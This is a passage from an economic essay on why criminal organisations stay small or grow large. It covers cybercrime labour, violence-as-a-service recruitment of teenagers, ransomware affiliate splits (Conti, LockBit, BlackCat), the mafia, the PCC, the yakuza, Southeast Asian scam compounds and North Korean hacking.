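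The same reasoning applies to chemists and programmers, and it suggests that criminals can more easily afford specialists with poor legal job prospects. An accountant who has already lost the right to practise and earns $40,000 would need only about $58,000 to work for criminals. Programmers are cheaper in places where legal technology jobs are few or badly paid. The ransomware group Conti paid its programmers monthly salaries. Some online scam operations hold their workers captive instead of competing for them in the labour market.

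Many criminal businesses need a professional only occasionally. Europol describes a tobacco-smuggling network that relied on an IT specialist to hide recipients' names in customs documents. Paying for a single task costs less than a salary, but it reveals the crime to someone with a good legal job to return to and little reason to stay loyal.

Much of the work in cybercrime requires less skill than outsiders imagine. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on an archive of posts from cybercrime forums and eleven interviews with people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites or online gamers off the internet for a fee. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance, such as renting servers, moving them when a hosting company banned the service, and answering customers who did not understand how to use it. Forum moderators read and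 approved large numbers of posts, often for about $20 a month or for nothing. Some made money by promoting the services of favoured members.

Even so, Collier and colleagues report a shortage of competent people willing to manage the servers. Server managers earn moderate pay, learn little and get no admiration from other hackers. When one quits, the service can quickly become unreliable and lose customers. Newer services therefore often resell the capacity of a few larger ones that have solved the problem. One provider said that 70 per cent of its attack power came from other sites. A shortage of staff can therefore keep most firms small while helping a few grow.

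Boredom also makes people leave. One participant wrote of a network of hijacked devices, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". Light Blue Touchpaper's later summary, *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, says that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the courts. The researchers' interviews could exaggerate this, because they recruited people through the services' own websites and chat channels, where they were unlikely to meet anyone in prison. The work they studied is also at the low end of cybercrime, and a ransomware attack on a large company may be much more exciting.

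### Teenagers hired for one job

Some European gangs now hire strangers online for a single act of violence, and many of the recruits are children. *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026) describes recruiters who look for children as young as 13 on gaming sites and messaging apps. *Adolescentes recrutados para matar* (Sandford, 2026) reports that the Foxtrot network, which recruits teenagers in this way, has been blamed for about 35 killings in Europe. The headline of *Mreža smrti hara Evropom* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, gives the price of a killing as €25,000.

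In April 2025 Europol set up a task force called GRIMM to deal with this trade, which it calls "violence as a service". In its first year the task force made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people linked to the trade, according to the Associated Press's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests* (2026). Europol also says that minors are involved in over 70 per cent of criminal markets. That figure is the share of kinds of crime in which some minors take part, not the share of criminals who are minors.

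Recruiters seek out young people without a criminal record, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. This is almost the opposite of hiring a cousin or a former cellmate. A clean record makes a teenager harder for the police to identify, but it doesn't show whether the teenager is reliable. The recruiter doesn't need to know much about somebody who will do one job and may never learn the recruiter's real name.

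Hired teenagers are likely to be worse at killing than experienced criminals. In March 2025 a teenager hired to kill shot two boys who were leaving a gym in Stockholm. One of them, 16-year-old Rio, died, and detectives told his mother that he had been in the wrong place. One case does not establish how often hired teenagers fail. A recruiter who pays only for a completed killing may not mind failures much, because a failed attempt costs little more than the weapon and the travel.

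Neither the recruiter nor the teenager has much reason to be loyal. The recruiter doesn't expect to hire the teenager again, so refusing to pay saves money, and a 15-year-old has no way to collect €25,000. The teenager gains by telling the police everything, but may know only a username and a set of instructions. Hiring someone who knows so little can be safer for the gang than employing a trusted gunman who knows where the boss lives. The gang can also order more violence without adding permanent members, so the number of members is a less reliable measure of how much harm it can do.

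Somebody still has to find the teenagers, supply the weapons and give the orders, and this person deals with both the gang and many recruits. In August and September 2026 police arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France (The Brussels Times, *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco*, 2026). Police had classed one of them, a man in his mid-20s arrested in Paris, as a "High Value Target" because of his alleged role in recruitment.

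## Why is cybercrime divided among specialists?

Skilled workers are expensive for criminals to hire and risky to keep, so many cybercriminals buy what they need from other criminals. This trade in criminal tools and skills is called crime-as-a-service. A single ransomware attack can involve four or five separate businesses whose owners know each other only by username. One group, Conti, however, did much of the work with salaried staff.

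### Who gets what from a ransom

An access seller obtains a way into a company's network and sells it. An affiliate buys it, copies the company's data and usually locks its computers. The operator supplies the ransomware software, the website where victims pay, and a "leak site" that names victims who refuse. A launderer then disguises where the money came from. The affiliate usually negotiates with the victim, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti's leaked messages. But the operator Qilin negotiates for its affiliates, according to *The State of Ransomware* (2025), a quarterly report from the security company Check Point Research.

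Affiliates usually keep most of the ransom; Qilin's reportedly keep 80 to 85 per cent. The Conti study found 17 payments that the recipients had immediately divided between two wallets in exact proportions. Conti's share ranged from 5 to 40 per cent and was most often 20 per cent. Its predecessor, Ryuk, had most often taken 35 per cent. Competition for good affiliates may have reduced the operators' share, although both samples are small.

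Access sellers took in only about $14 million in 2025, when ransoms came to about $820 million, according to figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 because sellers flooded the market.

Launderers serve many kinds of criminals besides ransomware groups. They handled more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times the ransom total, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026).

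If a victim pays $400,000, the operator takes 20 per cent, or $80,000, and the affiliate gets $320,000. A 10 per cent laundering fee leaves the affiliate $288,000. If only one victim in five pays, the affiliate has to buy access to five companies for each ransom, which costs only about $2,200 at $439 each. The real cost is higher because many attempts fail before the affiliate can demand anything.

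### Why buy these services instead of hiring?

In Coase's terms, a firm buys a service when buying it costs less than organising the work internally. Access to a network is easy to buy because there are many sellers and the buyer can quickly check that it works. Criminal forums can also offer escrow.

Paying affiliates a share of the ransom saves the operator from supervising them, because they earn nothing until a victim pays. A salaried hacker gets paid even in a month without a successful attack, and the boss may not know whether the hacker was unlucky or lazy.

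The software gets cheaper per attack as more people use it, while every break-in takes fresh work. If the software and websites cost $1 million a year, that comes to $50,000 per attack for 20 attacks and $2,000 for 500. An operator can get this saving by letting hundreds of affiliates use the software without employing any of them, so a very small firm can handle many attacks. Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest groups, showed a core team of about nine people who used AI tools and a wider network of affiliates (Check Point Research, *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*, 2026).

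Williamson's argument for putting two businesses under one owner applies when neither can easily replace the other. But an affiliate's skills are useful to any ransomware operator, and an affiliate can also set up alone. Allan Liska, a ransomware expert at the security company Recorded Future, says in The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups* that leaked ransomware code is plentiful and most of the other tools are free or pirated.

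A newcomer lacks a reputation. Victims who need their files back are more likely to pay a group known to return them. A large operator therefore has a reason to make sure its decryption software works, while a group that expects to disappear in a few months does not. Obscura, a small group, used software with a fault that permanently destroyed any file larger than one gigabyte, even if the victim paid (Check Point Research, *The State of Ransomware*, 2026). Affiliates give up a fifth of the ransom partly to use a name that victims trust.

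### Conti's 87 employees

Conti was among the top three ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021. Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, reported messages in which a manager called Mango said the payroll had 62 people on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Conti had separate departments for programmers, software testers, server administrators, hackers and people who took other companies' software apart to find weaknesses. A human resources department interviewed applicants. Employees worked five days a week in staggered shifts, and Conti paid them in bitcoin on the 1st and 15th of each month.

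Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, although some programmers made $5,000 to $10,000. In one message, Mango listed teams totalling 81 people, with a monthly payroll of $146,294, or about $1,800 each. The organisation may have had more than 87 employees, since one of its chat servers had 463 usernames, but some of those probably belonged to affiliates, and one person could use several.

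Some of Conti's employees did not know whom they worked for. Conti recruited on ordinary Russian job sites, and a recruiter told one developer that the work was testing security for big clients. Workers wondered why their employer paid in cryptocurrency and never gave its name. This deception let Conti advertise jobs openly, which an illegal business can rarely do. It may also have kept wages down, since people who think a job is legal have less to tell the police and do not ask for extra pay to cover the risk of prison.

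Keeping these workers was harder. Testers had to check about every four hours whether an update to Microsoft's antivirus program could detect Conti's software, and one manager told a new tester that the work was monotonous. Staff complained of working for days without a break, and many left. Rival groups approached some of the best people. Conti also dismissed many employees at once after security breaches, and then had to recruit again. *Ransomware HR* (Martin, Whelan and Bright, 2025) found that Conti used various personnel practices to improve satisfaction and commitment, but the messages about burnout suggest they had limited success.

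Conti's managers also made the kinds of mistakes that Coase expected in a growing firm. Several times a week, somebody had to beg for money to pay overdue bills for servers and internet addresses. Once, the group forgot to renew an address and probably lost control of the infected computers that depended on it. Krebs on Security judged Conti "highly effective — if also remarkably inefficient".

Even Conti contracted out much of its spam, worked with affiliates, and got into many victims' computers through Emotet, a criminal service with more than 50 programmers of its own.

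Conti's profits from this arrangement are hard to estimate. The Conti study traced $77.9 million in ransoms and $31.2 million in expenses, and concluded that income was more than double costs. But affiliates took part of the ransoms. If Conti kept only 20 per cent, its income was $15.6 million, about half its expenses. The traced ransoms are certainly incomplete, since Chainalysis found $180 million for 2021 alone, and 20 per cent of that would be $36 million. Conti may also have kept a larger share when its own employees carried out the attack.

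In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti publicly supported the Russian government. Within days, a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing Conti's internal messages, including more than 168,000 from one server. The messages revealed roles, salaries and the addresses of bitcoin wallets. Many of those wallets had sent money to exchanges that check their customers' identities, so investigators could look for the owners' real names. In May the US government offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's members, and the group shut down that month.

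The leak may not have been the main cause. The Gentlemen suffered a leak too, which its administrator acknowledged on 4 May 2026 (Check Point Research (2026)), and still listed 339 victims between July and September. Conti's support for Russia also made victims worry that paying a ransom would break sanctions, and its members could join other groups. One member, known as Tramp, moved to Black Basta and later ran another group, Devman. Interpol put him on its wanted list in January 2026.

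### LockBit after the police seizure

LockBit relied on affiliates, and before 2024 it accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of all victims named on leak sites, a much larger share than any ransomware group has today. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its servers in Operation Cronos. The seized systems showed that the criminals had often kept victims' data after payment, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). The operation therefore damaged both LockBit's equipment and its reputation with victims who might pay.

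They had also infiltrated the group, as the FBI had done with another group, Hive. John Fokker of the security company Trellix told The Record that these operations made criminals suspicious of each other, and especially of new members. An operator that accepts affiliates easily can grow quickly, but undercover officers can also join it more easily.

LockBit's main administrator was never caught and launched a new version in September 2025. New affiliates had to pay a deposit of about $500. LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest group, but the number fell in each of the next two quarters and LockBit dropped out of the top ten. Researchers suggest that former affiliates had found new partners and did not want to return (Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

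### How BlackCat cheated its affiliate

An operator usually controls the payment website, so an affiliate who carries out an attack depends on the operator to hand over the money. In early 2024 an affiliate of BlackCat, also called AlphV, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. BlackCat's operators kept all of it, put up a fake notice saying police had seized their site, and disappeared.

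At an 80:20 split, honest operators would have received $4.4 million, so cheating brought in an extra $17.6 million. Suppose honesty would also have brought them $2 million a month in future commissions. It would then have earned them more than cheating only if they had at least a 90 per cent chance of staying in business each month. The FBI had disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, so the operators had good reason to think their chances were lower than that.

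The affiliate still had the stolen data and offered it through another operator, RansomHub. UnitedHealth, which had already paid, faced extortion again. RansomHub expelled the affiliate almost a year later and soon closed too.

Smaller disputes can also split a group. The founder of The Gentlemen was a Qilin affiliate who left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. A salaried hacker can have a similar quarrel with an employer, but an experienced affiliate already has the skills and contacts to start a rival business.

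### Why the counts disagree

Check Point Research counts a group as active if it names at least one victim on a leak site during the quarter. Its reports give these figures:

| Quarter | Active groups | Listed victims | Share of the ten largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 51 | 977 | 68% |
| January–March 2025 | – | 2,285 | 71% |
| April–June 2025 | – | 1,607 | 63% |
| July–September 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 56% |
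| January–March 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | 91 | 2,139 | 58% |
| July–September 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% |

Black Kite, another security company, counted 146 active groups by June 2026 (Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026*), while Check Point counted 91 for that quarter. Much of the gap could come from the length of time each company looks at, because a count over a longer period will be higher even if the number of groups active at any one time is the same. Check Point counted 117 groups in the third quarter, 51 of which had named no victims in the second. Adding those 51 to the 91 gives 142 different groups in six months.

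The companies agree much more closely on the number of victims. Check Point counted 4,261 in the first half of 2026, and Bitdefender counted 4,641 (inside-it.ch (2026), in *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr*). For the third quarter, Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks and Check Point counted 2,830 (Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). If a company misses a group that named two victims, its victim total hardly changes, but its count of groups falls by one.

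None of these companies can reliably count separate businesses, because groups often change names and the same people may use two names at once. Groups also vary greatly in size. When Spanish and German police dismantled KillSec in 2026, they arrested three people, including a 16-year-old. The security consultancy S-RM counts groups from its own cases instead of leak sites, though name changes can still distort its count. It dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before (DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026)).

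Leak sites also exaggerate the growth in attacks, because they mostly name victims who have not paid, so their lists grow when fewer victims pay. A group that attacks 100 companies has 20 left to name if 80 of them pay, but 75 if only 25 do. Some lists also include old cases. A group called DeadLock named most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, apparently from earlier attacks.

### More attacks, but no more money

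Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid $567 million in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023 (IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*). Its estimates for 2024 and 2025 are $892 million and $820 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* puts the 2025 total at about $850 million, roughly the same as in 2024. Ransomware income was therefore about flat in 2025, while the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by 50 per cent.

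The share of victims who pay fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2025, according to Chainalysis (Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*). Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, found that nearly 80 per cent of its cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment (Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026)). But the security company Proofpoint put the share who pay at 54 per cent worldwide, as reported by SC Media. The downward trend in Chainalysis's and Coveware's data is more convincing than any single figure for the current share.

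Victims who do pay often pay a lot. Between the second and third quarters, the median payment in Coveware's cases rose 167 per cent to $400,000, while the average fell 45 per cent to about $1.03 million. Chainalysis found a much lower median of $59,565 for 2025, perhaps because small victims are less likely to hire a company like Coveware.

Many groups now steal data without locking any computers, and demand money to keep it secret. Victims cannot check that the attackers have deleted the data. A 2026 leak of the Silent Ransom Group's chats identified several victims that had paid for secrecy. A well-known name matters less here than when victims need working decryption software, and affiliates no longer need the operator's software. In Coveware's cases, attackers working alone were as common as any single group, at 6 per cent each.

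### Is the market fragmenting or going through a cycle?

In May 2026 Check Point Research reported that the ransomware market was consolidating after two years of steady fragmentation. It attributed this to a familiar cycle in which police close a large group, its affiliates scatter, and the surviving groups recruit them and grow. For example, Qilin's victims rose from 36 a month to 75 after RansomHub closed.

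The table fits a cycle better than steady fragmentation, because the ten largest groups' share of named victims was 71 per cent in early 2025, fell to 56 and returned to 71 a year later. The early 2025 figure is partly due to a single campaign by the group Cl0p, which added about 390 victims at once. By the third quarter of 2026 the share had fallen again, to 49 per cent. The ten largest groups named about 1,510 victims in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,390 in the third, while the other groups' total rose from about 610 to 1,440.

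The longer trend also seems to be towards more and smaller groups. The low point in 2026 was below the one in 2025, and there were more groups. The ten largest groups' share fell from 69 per cent in 2022 to about half in 2025, according to data from the security company Malwarebytes reported by The Record. About 50 groups appeared each year and 30 left. No group has regained LockBit's old position. Qilin, the largest in the third quarter of 2026, had 13 per cent of listed victims, and The Gentlemen had 12 per cent (Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*).

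The market seems to go through cycles while gradually fragmenting. The leading groups' share could easily recover in 2027, as it did in early 2026. But cheap access and leaked software make it easy for affiliates to leave, and a group that dominates the market as LockBit did becomes an obvious target for the police. One group would probably regain lasting dominance only if its operators offered affiliates something they could not get elsewhere, such as safety from arrest.

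## When have criminal organisations grown very large?

A ransomware operator can rarely promise its affiliates safety from arrest, because usually only a government can provide it. Some of the largest known criminal organisations, with tens of thousands of members or billions of dollars in takings, have had a government on their side or have grown up where the government did very little. In each case somebody supplied part of what illegal businesses normally lack, such as protection from the police, a way to settle disputes or a supply of workers.

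### Order in the lemon groves and the prisons

Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812. Land passed from the barons to many more owners, who could no longer rely on the barons' private guards. Later governments, including that of united Italy from 1861, had few police in the countryside, and the owner of a lemon grove could lose a year's crop in a night. Owners paid armed men to protect them. Some of these men also settled disputes and threatened anyone who would not pay. Mafia families grew out of this trade and replaced the police and the courts.

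The result was more a set of local groups than one big organisation. *21st-Century Yakuza* (Rankin, 2012) cites an estimate of 25,000 organised crime members in all of Italy. They belong to several mafias, each made up of many families.

Brazil's largest criminal group, the Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Capital Command), or PCC, began in prisons, where the authorities did little to protect inmates. In 1992 police killed 111 inmates while putting down a riot at the Carandiru prison in São Paulo. The next year, eight prisoners elsewhere in the state founded the PCC as a mutual defence society. It forbade prisoners to kill each other without permission, held hearings when they quarrelled, and used members' dues to pay for lawyers and family visits. In recent years prosecutors have put its membership at up to 40,000 and its income at around $1 billion a year, much of it from cocaine.

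The PCC's power inside prisons also gives it power over criminals who are still free. If a drug dealer has a 20 per cent chance of going to prison each year, he has a 67 per cent chance of going there within five years. A dealer who cheats the PCC today will therefore probably meet its members later in prison, where he can't escape them. Arrests usually weaken a criminal group, but they can make the PCC stronger. The number of prisoners in São Paulo state roughly quadrupled in the two decades after 1994, and each new prisoner was a possible recruit.

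The PCC's business, like the 'Ndrangheta's, is smaller than its membership figure suggests. Many PCC members run their own drug businesses, and the organisation provides them with rules, contacts and credit.

### Japan's legal gangs

Japan's yakuza had a different advantage, in that belonging to a gang is legal. Conventus Law (2016) describes a bronze nameplate on the Tokyo office of the Sumiyoshi-kai, one of the largest syndicates, and gang members who carry business cards and sometimes have pension plans. It gives the Yamaguchi-gumi, the biggest syndicate, 23,400 members and an estimated income of more than $6 billion a year. That would be about $256,000 per member, which is hard to reconcile with Rankin's report that many yakuza were short of money.

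For decades the authorities also found the gangs useful. Rankin writes that business leaders hired them against trade unions, and that in 1960 the government asked yakuza bosses to lend tens of thousands of men as guards for President Eisenhower's planned visit. Police ignored illegal casinos in return for information. Yakuza membership peaked at more than 180,000 in the early 1960s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Aging Population and Stricter Regulations Accelerate Decline*.

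The yakuza could use ordinary banks and landlords, and they sold other people a substitute for lawyers and courts. In *The Dark Side of Private Ordering*, Milhaupt and West (2000) found that yakuza membership tended to be lower when there were more civil lawsuits, bankruptcies and outstanding loans. They concluded that the gangs collect debts, settle disputes and lend money where lawful institutions do these things badly. Membership was also lower when people reported more crimes, which Milhaupt and West take as evidence that the yakuza keep other criminals under control. However, people may also report fewer crimes if they fear a gang.

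In *A Forensic Analysis of "The Dark Side of Private Ordering"*, Bennett accepts the statistics for 1972 to 1995 but doubts that they reveal a general rule. Milhaupt and West thought that Japan, like Russia a century later, had created modern property rights too quickly for the state to enforce them. Bennett replies that Japan's early system enforced them well. From 1890, bailiffs earned commission for evicting tenants and seizing goods, and could hire deputies, who by the 1950s included strongmen. Gaps in enforcement opened later, as lawyers gained a monopoly on debt collection in the 1930s, a wartime law of 1941 made tenants hard to evict, and a 1966 law abolished the deputies. Bennett suspects that many of the deputies then took their skills to the gangs.

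Yakuza membership had already peaked by 1966, so the loss of the deputies may explain what the gangs did afterwards, but not how they became so large. Bennett also gives the *sokaiya* as an example of criminals who exploit a gap in the law without filling it. Weak rules on what companies must disclose have helped them extort money from Japanese companies for more than a century, and it is not clear that they provide any useful service in return.

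A Japanese law that took effect in 1992 let the authorities blacklist gangs and forbid them to demand protection money. Police also arrested yakuza on any charge they could find, including a gang leader's failure to vaccinate a dog against rabies, according to Gendai ismedia's *30 years from the Bōtaihō (Anti-yakuza law)* (2023). Milhaupt and West had found no sign that arrests kept the gangs from growing.

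Between 2009 and 2011, local governments instead tried to cut the yakuza off from lawful business. Japan Subculture Research Center explains that the new ordinances penalised companies that paid or traded with gangs. Banks, telephone companies and landlords had to add a contract clause asking customers whether they were yakuza, so members had to admit it and be refused, or lie and risk prosecution.

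The table combines the counts above with the latest police figures, from Nippon.com's *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*:

| Year | Full members | Full and associate members |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | – | over 180,000 |
| 1990 | 68,700 | – |
| 1992 | 56,600 | – |
| 2010 | 36,000 | 78,600 |
| 2025 | 9,400 | 17,600 |

Full membership fell quickly after the 1992 law, but the total including associates did not drop below 80,000 until 2010. Many full members probably became associates. After the ordinances, the numbers of full members and associates both fell. The total shrank by about 9.5 per cent a year, compared with an average of less than 2 per cent a year between the early 1960s and 2010.

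The decline had other causes besides the ordinances. Members were getting old, and young men could earn more elsewhere. Rankin quotes a former yakuza who said in 2009 that his gang had dismissed about a third of its middle-ranking men because they could not pay their dues. Income from protection money was also falling. In the mid-1990s a Tokyo brothel might have paid ¥1 million a month, but by 2012 few paid more than ¥150,000. Some members have presumably hidden their membership to keep a bank account, which makes the fall look larger than it is. Even so, the ordinances seem to have greatly accelerated the decline. Membership is still legal, but it became worth much less without a bank account or an office lease.

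Much of the crime has moved to smaller groups called *tokuryū*, which recruit people on social media for a fraud or a robbery and then break up. Japanese police arrested 6,679 people linked to these groups in 2025, almost as many as the 7,335 yakuza and associates they arrested. But some of the groups work for the yakuza. Police say that yakuza now commit a wider range of crimes by controlling tokuryū (Adnkronos, *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025*, 2026). Officials in Osaka, where gang membership has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000, gave a similar warning in November 2026 (News On Japan, *Osaka Gang Membership Falls From 10,000 to 1,000*).

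### Monopolies for sale

Corrupt police can also help one criminal business take over a market by arresting its competitors. The economist Thomas Schelling described this arrangement in 1967, using evidence from the Kefauver committee's hearings about bookmaking in Miami. A bookmaker with no competitors can offer worse odds and keep more of each bet, then share the extra profit with the police. In Miami, criminals took the initiative and used the police to license and tax bookmakers for them. According to the National Institute of Justice essay, Schelling thought a better organised police force could have used the criminals as its tax collectors instead.

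The Miami Beach syndicate at the centre of the hearings handled tens of millions of dollars in bets a year in the late 1940s. Thirty years later, when a dollar bought much less, the largest numbers bank that Reuter and Rubinstein found in New York took $17 million.

Reuter accepts Schelling's reasoning only where one police force has sole authority. Suppose a police chief can collect $20,000 a year from each of 20 bookmakers, $400,000 in all, or sell one of them a monopoly for $900,000. The monopoly gives the other 19 a reason to complain to the FBI or the tax authorities. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one does is 62 per cent. If exposure would cost the chief the equivalent of $1 million, the monopoly is worth only about $280,000 after allowing for that risk. That is less than he would collect in small bribes, which leave all 20 bookmakers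 in business and with less to complain about.

Small bribes also get easier with repetition. An officer who has taken a bookmaker's money once without being arrested knows that the bookmaker is probably not an informant, and may charge less the next time. This helps bookmakers stay in business but does not remove their competitors.

Chicago's experience during Prohibition fits this account. In the early 1920s politicians in each ward had their own power over the police, and bootleggers fought violently for territory. William Dever, mayor from 1923 to 1927, reduced police corruption, which further delayed any stable division of the city among the gangs. They achieved one only later, helped by corruption at the top of the police force. Officials at the time estimated that Al Capone's organisation took in around $100 million a year, although nobody had reliable accounts.

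### Compounds too large to hide

Criminals in Cambodia and Myanmar have built compounds for online fraud, with dormitories, offices and guards. Many of the workers answered advertisements for ordinary jobs and then could not leave. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. The combined total exceeds the estimated membership of all Mexico's cartels, although the workers are spread among many operators and are victims more than members.

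An ordinary criminal employer has to pay workers enough to make up for the risk of prison, whereas a compound that holds its workers captive can pay them almost nothing and spend the money on guards. Captives also know a great deal about the business, and would be ideal informants if they could reach a police force willing to act. A compound that holds thousands of them is therefore safe only while the local authorities protect it or ignore it.

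In Myanmar the local authority is often an armed group. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two leaders of one such group and a Cambodian compound operator, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury sanctions five over Southeast Asian scam operations*.

The best-documented case is the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property and banking. Its founder, Chen Zhi, had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. In an indictment filed in New York in October 2025, prosecutors accused Chen of running scam compounds with forced labour, and of using bribes and political influence to avoid raids. They said one associate had boasted of taking in more than $30 million a day in 2018. That would be about $11 billion a year, but a boast is weak evidence.

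The prosecutors had a better measure of the group's wealth in the bitcoin it held. The US government had taken control of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, and asked a court for permission to keep it. The group was therefore not short of capital.

Protection in Cambodia did not stop prosecutors in New York, and it did not last. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, and the Prince Group has since been dismantled, according to Greig's *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (2026). But this did not recover all the assets. Prince Group employees had been moving money to shell companies, relatives and assistants, so on 5 November the US Treasury announced a third round of sanctions, on 4 people and 41 companies. One target, Qiu Yong, has passports from three countries and controls companies in Hong Kong and the British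 Virgin Islands, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 46 Targets Tied to Prince Group Scam Network* (2026). The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reports that Chen's top associates also held large assets in Singapore. Cambodian officials could protect the buildings, but the owners kept much of the money in places with dependable courts, where foreign investigators could trace it.

The Treasury also named Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian man who led a group of scammers in Madagascar. The group took more than $400,000 from Americans, far less than the Prince Group's billions, although both ran the same basic business. One small group is not enough evidence that protection made the difference, since the Prince Group also had more capital, more workers and more time.

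### When the thief is a government

North Korea's hackers work for the government, so they don't need to bribe it. The state picks and trains them, pays their wages and will not extradite them. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group they call TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The theft was more than seven times the total of all ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2025, and roughly a fifth of what outside economists estimate North Korea produces in a year.

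North Korea's government does not consider TraderTraitor an illegal enterprise, so the group can plan for years without worrying that its leader will be arrested or that a lender will want to see its books. A hacker who wanted to inform on it would first have to get out of the North Korean state's reach, and any family left behind would be in danger. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that, according to US agencies, stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funds for North Korea's weapons and military programmes. The state therefore has reasons beyond profit to keep paying the hackers.

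But stolen cryptocurrency is useful income only once somebody exchanges it for ordinary money or goods. Within days the hackers had made thousands of transactions, many of them apparently automated, to disguise where the coins came from. The FBI published a list of their cryptocurrency addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block them. North Korea can supply hackers, computers and a refuge, but it has to find buyers for the coins abroad, so it may end up with much less than $6.3 billion.

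The enormous sum stolen from Binance is also weak evidence of a large organisation, because a few dozen skilled hackers might be able to steal as much as a few thousand.

### Are profit and violence enough?

A simpler explanation is that criminal organisations grow very large when their trade is very profitable or when they are more ruthless than their rivals. All the organisations described here wanted money, and most used or threatened violence.

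Profit alone explains little about which criminal groups grow. By official estimates, cocaine, heroin and marijuana brought in at least three-quarters of all illegal market income in the United States around 1980, yet the National Institute of Justice essay found no group in control of any of them. The Mafia dominated heroin until about 1965, while the drug came through southern Europe, where the Mafia knew the people who processed it. In the 1970s Mexican gangs and people from other producing countries opened new routes, and the Mafia lost its hold, although heroin remained as profitable as before. The Mafia's advantage had come from its contacts, which its capacity for violence could not replace.

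Violence has also done little to help the yakuza's breakaway groups grow. About 2,000 members left the Yamaguchi-gumi in 2015 to form the Kobe Yamaguchi-gumi, and from 2019 the two groups fought a war that included a series of fatal shootings. By the end of 2025 the breakaway group had 280 members and associates, while the Yamaguchi-gumi, which was also shrinking, had 6,300.

The cocaine traffickers of Colombia and Mexico are the hardest cases for the view that criminal organisations grow large only where an institution is missing. They grew large on drug profits, recruit heavily to replace the members they lose, and only occasionally settle disputes for other criminals. Corrupt officials have helped many of them, so they don't clearly show whether profit and violence alone are enough. But the Medellín cartel became one of the richest criminal organisations in the world while at war with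 the Colombian state. Profit and violence may therefore be enough to make a group very large for a time. The cartel collapsed around the time that police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar, in 1993, less than twenty years after it began, whereas the Sicilian mafia has lasted for more than a century and a half.

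## Why can wrongdoing inside a legal company grow so large?

The yakuza declined much faster once they lost access to banks, landlords and business customers. A company whose main business is lawful has this access from the start and usually keeps it while part of the company breaks the law. It can still borrow, advertise, hire openly and sue people who don't pay.

### Only the people who know can inform

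The exposure formula counts only people who know about the crime. Nearly everyone who works for a heroin wholesaler knows, because jobs such as diluting heroin are obviously criminal. But a carmaker with 100,000 employees might have only 40 who know that its exhaust figures are false. If each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the fraud in a year, the chance that at least one does is 55 per cent. If all 100,000 knew, exposure would be practically certain.

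Employees who don't know about the wrongdoing also cost less. The warehouse worker in the earlier example wanted an extra $15,000 a year to cover the risk of prison. Paying that to 40 people costs $600,000 a year, while paying 100,000 people would cost $1.5 billion. Conti had to deceive recruits to avoid this extra pay, but an established carmaker can hire people to fit doors without lying to them about the job.

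Lenders look at the accounts of the whole company. A carmaker that falsifies its exhaust figures can still borrow because lenders expect it to repay them out of car sales, so they fund the fraud without knowing about it. This works only for offences that look like part of the ordinary business. A carmaker that wanted to produce heroin would have to tell many more people what it was doing.

### Volkswagen: few insiders, 585,000 cars

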